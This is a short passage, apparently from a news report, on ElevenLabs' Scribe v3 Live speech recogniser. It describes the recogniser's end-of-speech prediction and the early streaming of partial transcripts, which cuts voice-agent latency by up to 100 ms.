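A more immediate improvement in turn-taking had come two days before the summit with Scribe v3 Live, a new speech recogniser. It can wait until it predicts that the speaker has finished, instead of ending a transcript segment at the first pause. ElevenLabs also began sending unfinished transcripts as soon as the recogniser produces them, which removes up to 100 ms of delay. Callers benefit from this only if the agent uses the early transcripts to prepare its reply.
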